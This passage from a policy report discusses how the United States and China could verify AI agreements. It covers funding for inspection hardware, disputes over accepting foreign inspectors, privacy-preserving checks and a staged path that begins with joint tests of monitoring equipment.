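### Calls for public money

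Governments would have to pay for much of the research, since companies have little commercial reason to build equipment that lets a foreign state check their work. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that others would require major investment in new equipment and its installation.

Some of the pressure for this investment comes from inside the industry. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In automated AI research, AI systems develop better AI, which could speed up progress so much that governments would have little time to react. The employees' support matters because they know the technology and would have to work under the inspections. However,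 their letter does not commit their employers, and signing it is much easier than opening a data centre to a rival.

The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI ability, and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on technical capacity for verification. This preparation could begin before any treaty is agreed, so if a crisis suddenly made both governments willing to sign one, they would not have to wait years for the equipment.

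### Whether to accept foreign inspection

Opponents of inspection in the United States base their case on the country's lead over China. In June 2026, Bessent said that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Anthropic's *2028* (2026) similarly argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, which could use AI for repression and to change the balance of power. On this view, a Chinese inspector in an American laboratory might take home the methods that keep America ahead.

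Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If inspections leaked enough information to cut a six-month lead to three, the loss would be serious for a government that expected those months to decide the contest, but less so for one that expected both countries to reach a dangerous ability within the same year. People who disagree about inspection often disagree about how much a few months matter.

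Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reports. He seems to mean an international inspectorate with powers over American companies. Bilateral inspections might be easier to defend at home, because American officials would gain the same rights in China.

Reciprocity is one of the better American arguments for inspection. China can learn much about American developers from their publications, lawsuits and employees who talk about their work. The United States has fewer such sources in China and would probably gain more from each visit. China could refuse because it would gain less. It might accept if the agreement also eased American limits on chip sales, some of which are currently allowed under licence.

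Supporters of inspection also argue that it need not reveal much. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could use privacy-preserving computation to check each other's compliance without giving up their secrets. Amodo suggests that the parties define a narrow set of claims and withhold model weights, training data, customer data and unrelated details of the data centre.

This answer, like the comparison with nuclear inspection, is stronger for limits on computing than for judgements about safety. Most of the methods are also unproven at the scale of a frontier data centre, so an American or Chinese official could reasonably refuse to rely on them for national security today.

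There are options between full inspection and none. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. Each country would strengthen safety at home without having to admit the other's inspectors, and both would benefit from fewer accidents. But this depends on each government wanting safer AI for its own benefit. If one decided it could win by neglecting safety, the other would have no agreed way to detect this.

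Scher and colleagues also propose proceeding in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures before any limits take effect. Joint tests of monitoring equipment would fit in the first stage. The two countries could build a small cluster in a neutral place, run harmless models on it and let each side's engineers try to evade the monitoring. They would learn whether the equipment worked before having to rely on it, without either country having to open a real developer to the other.
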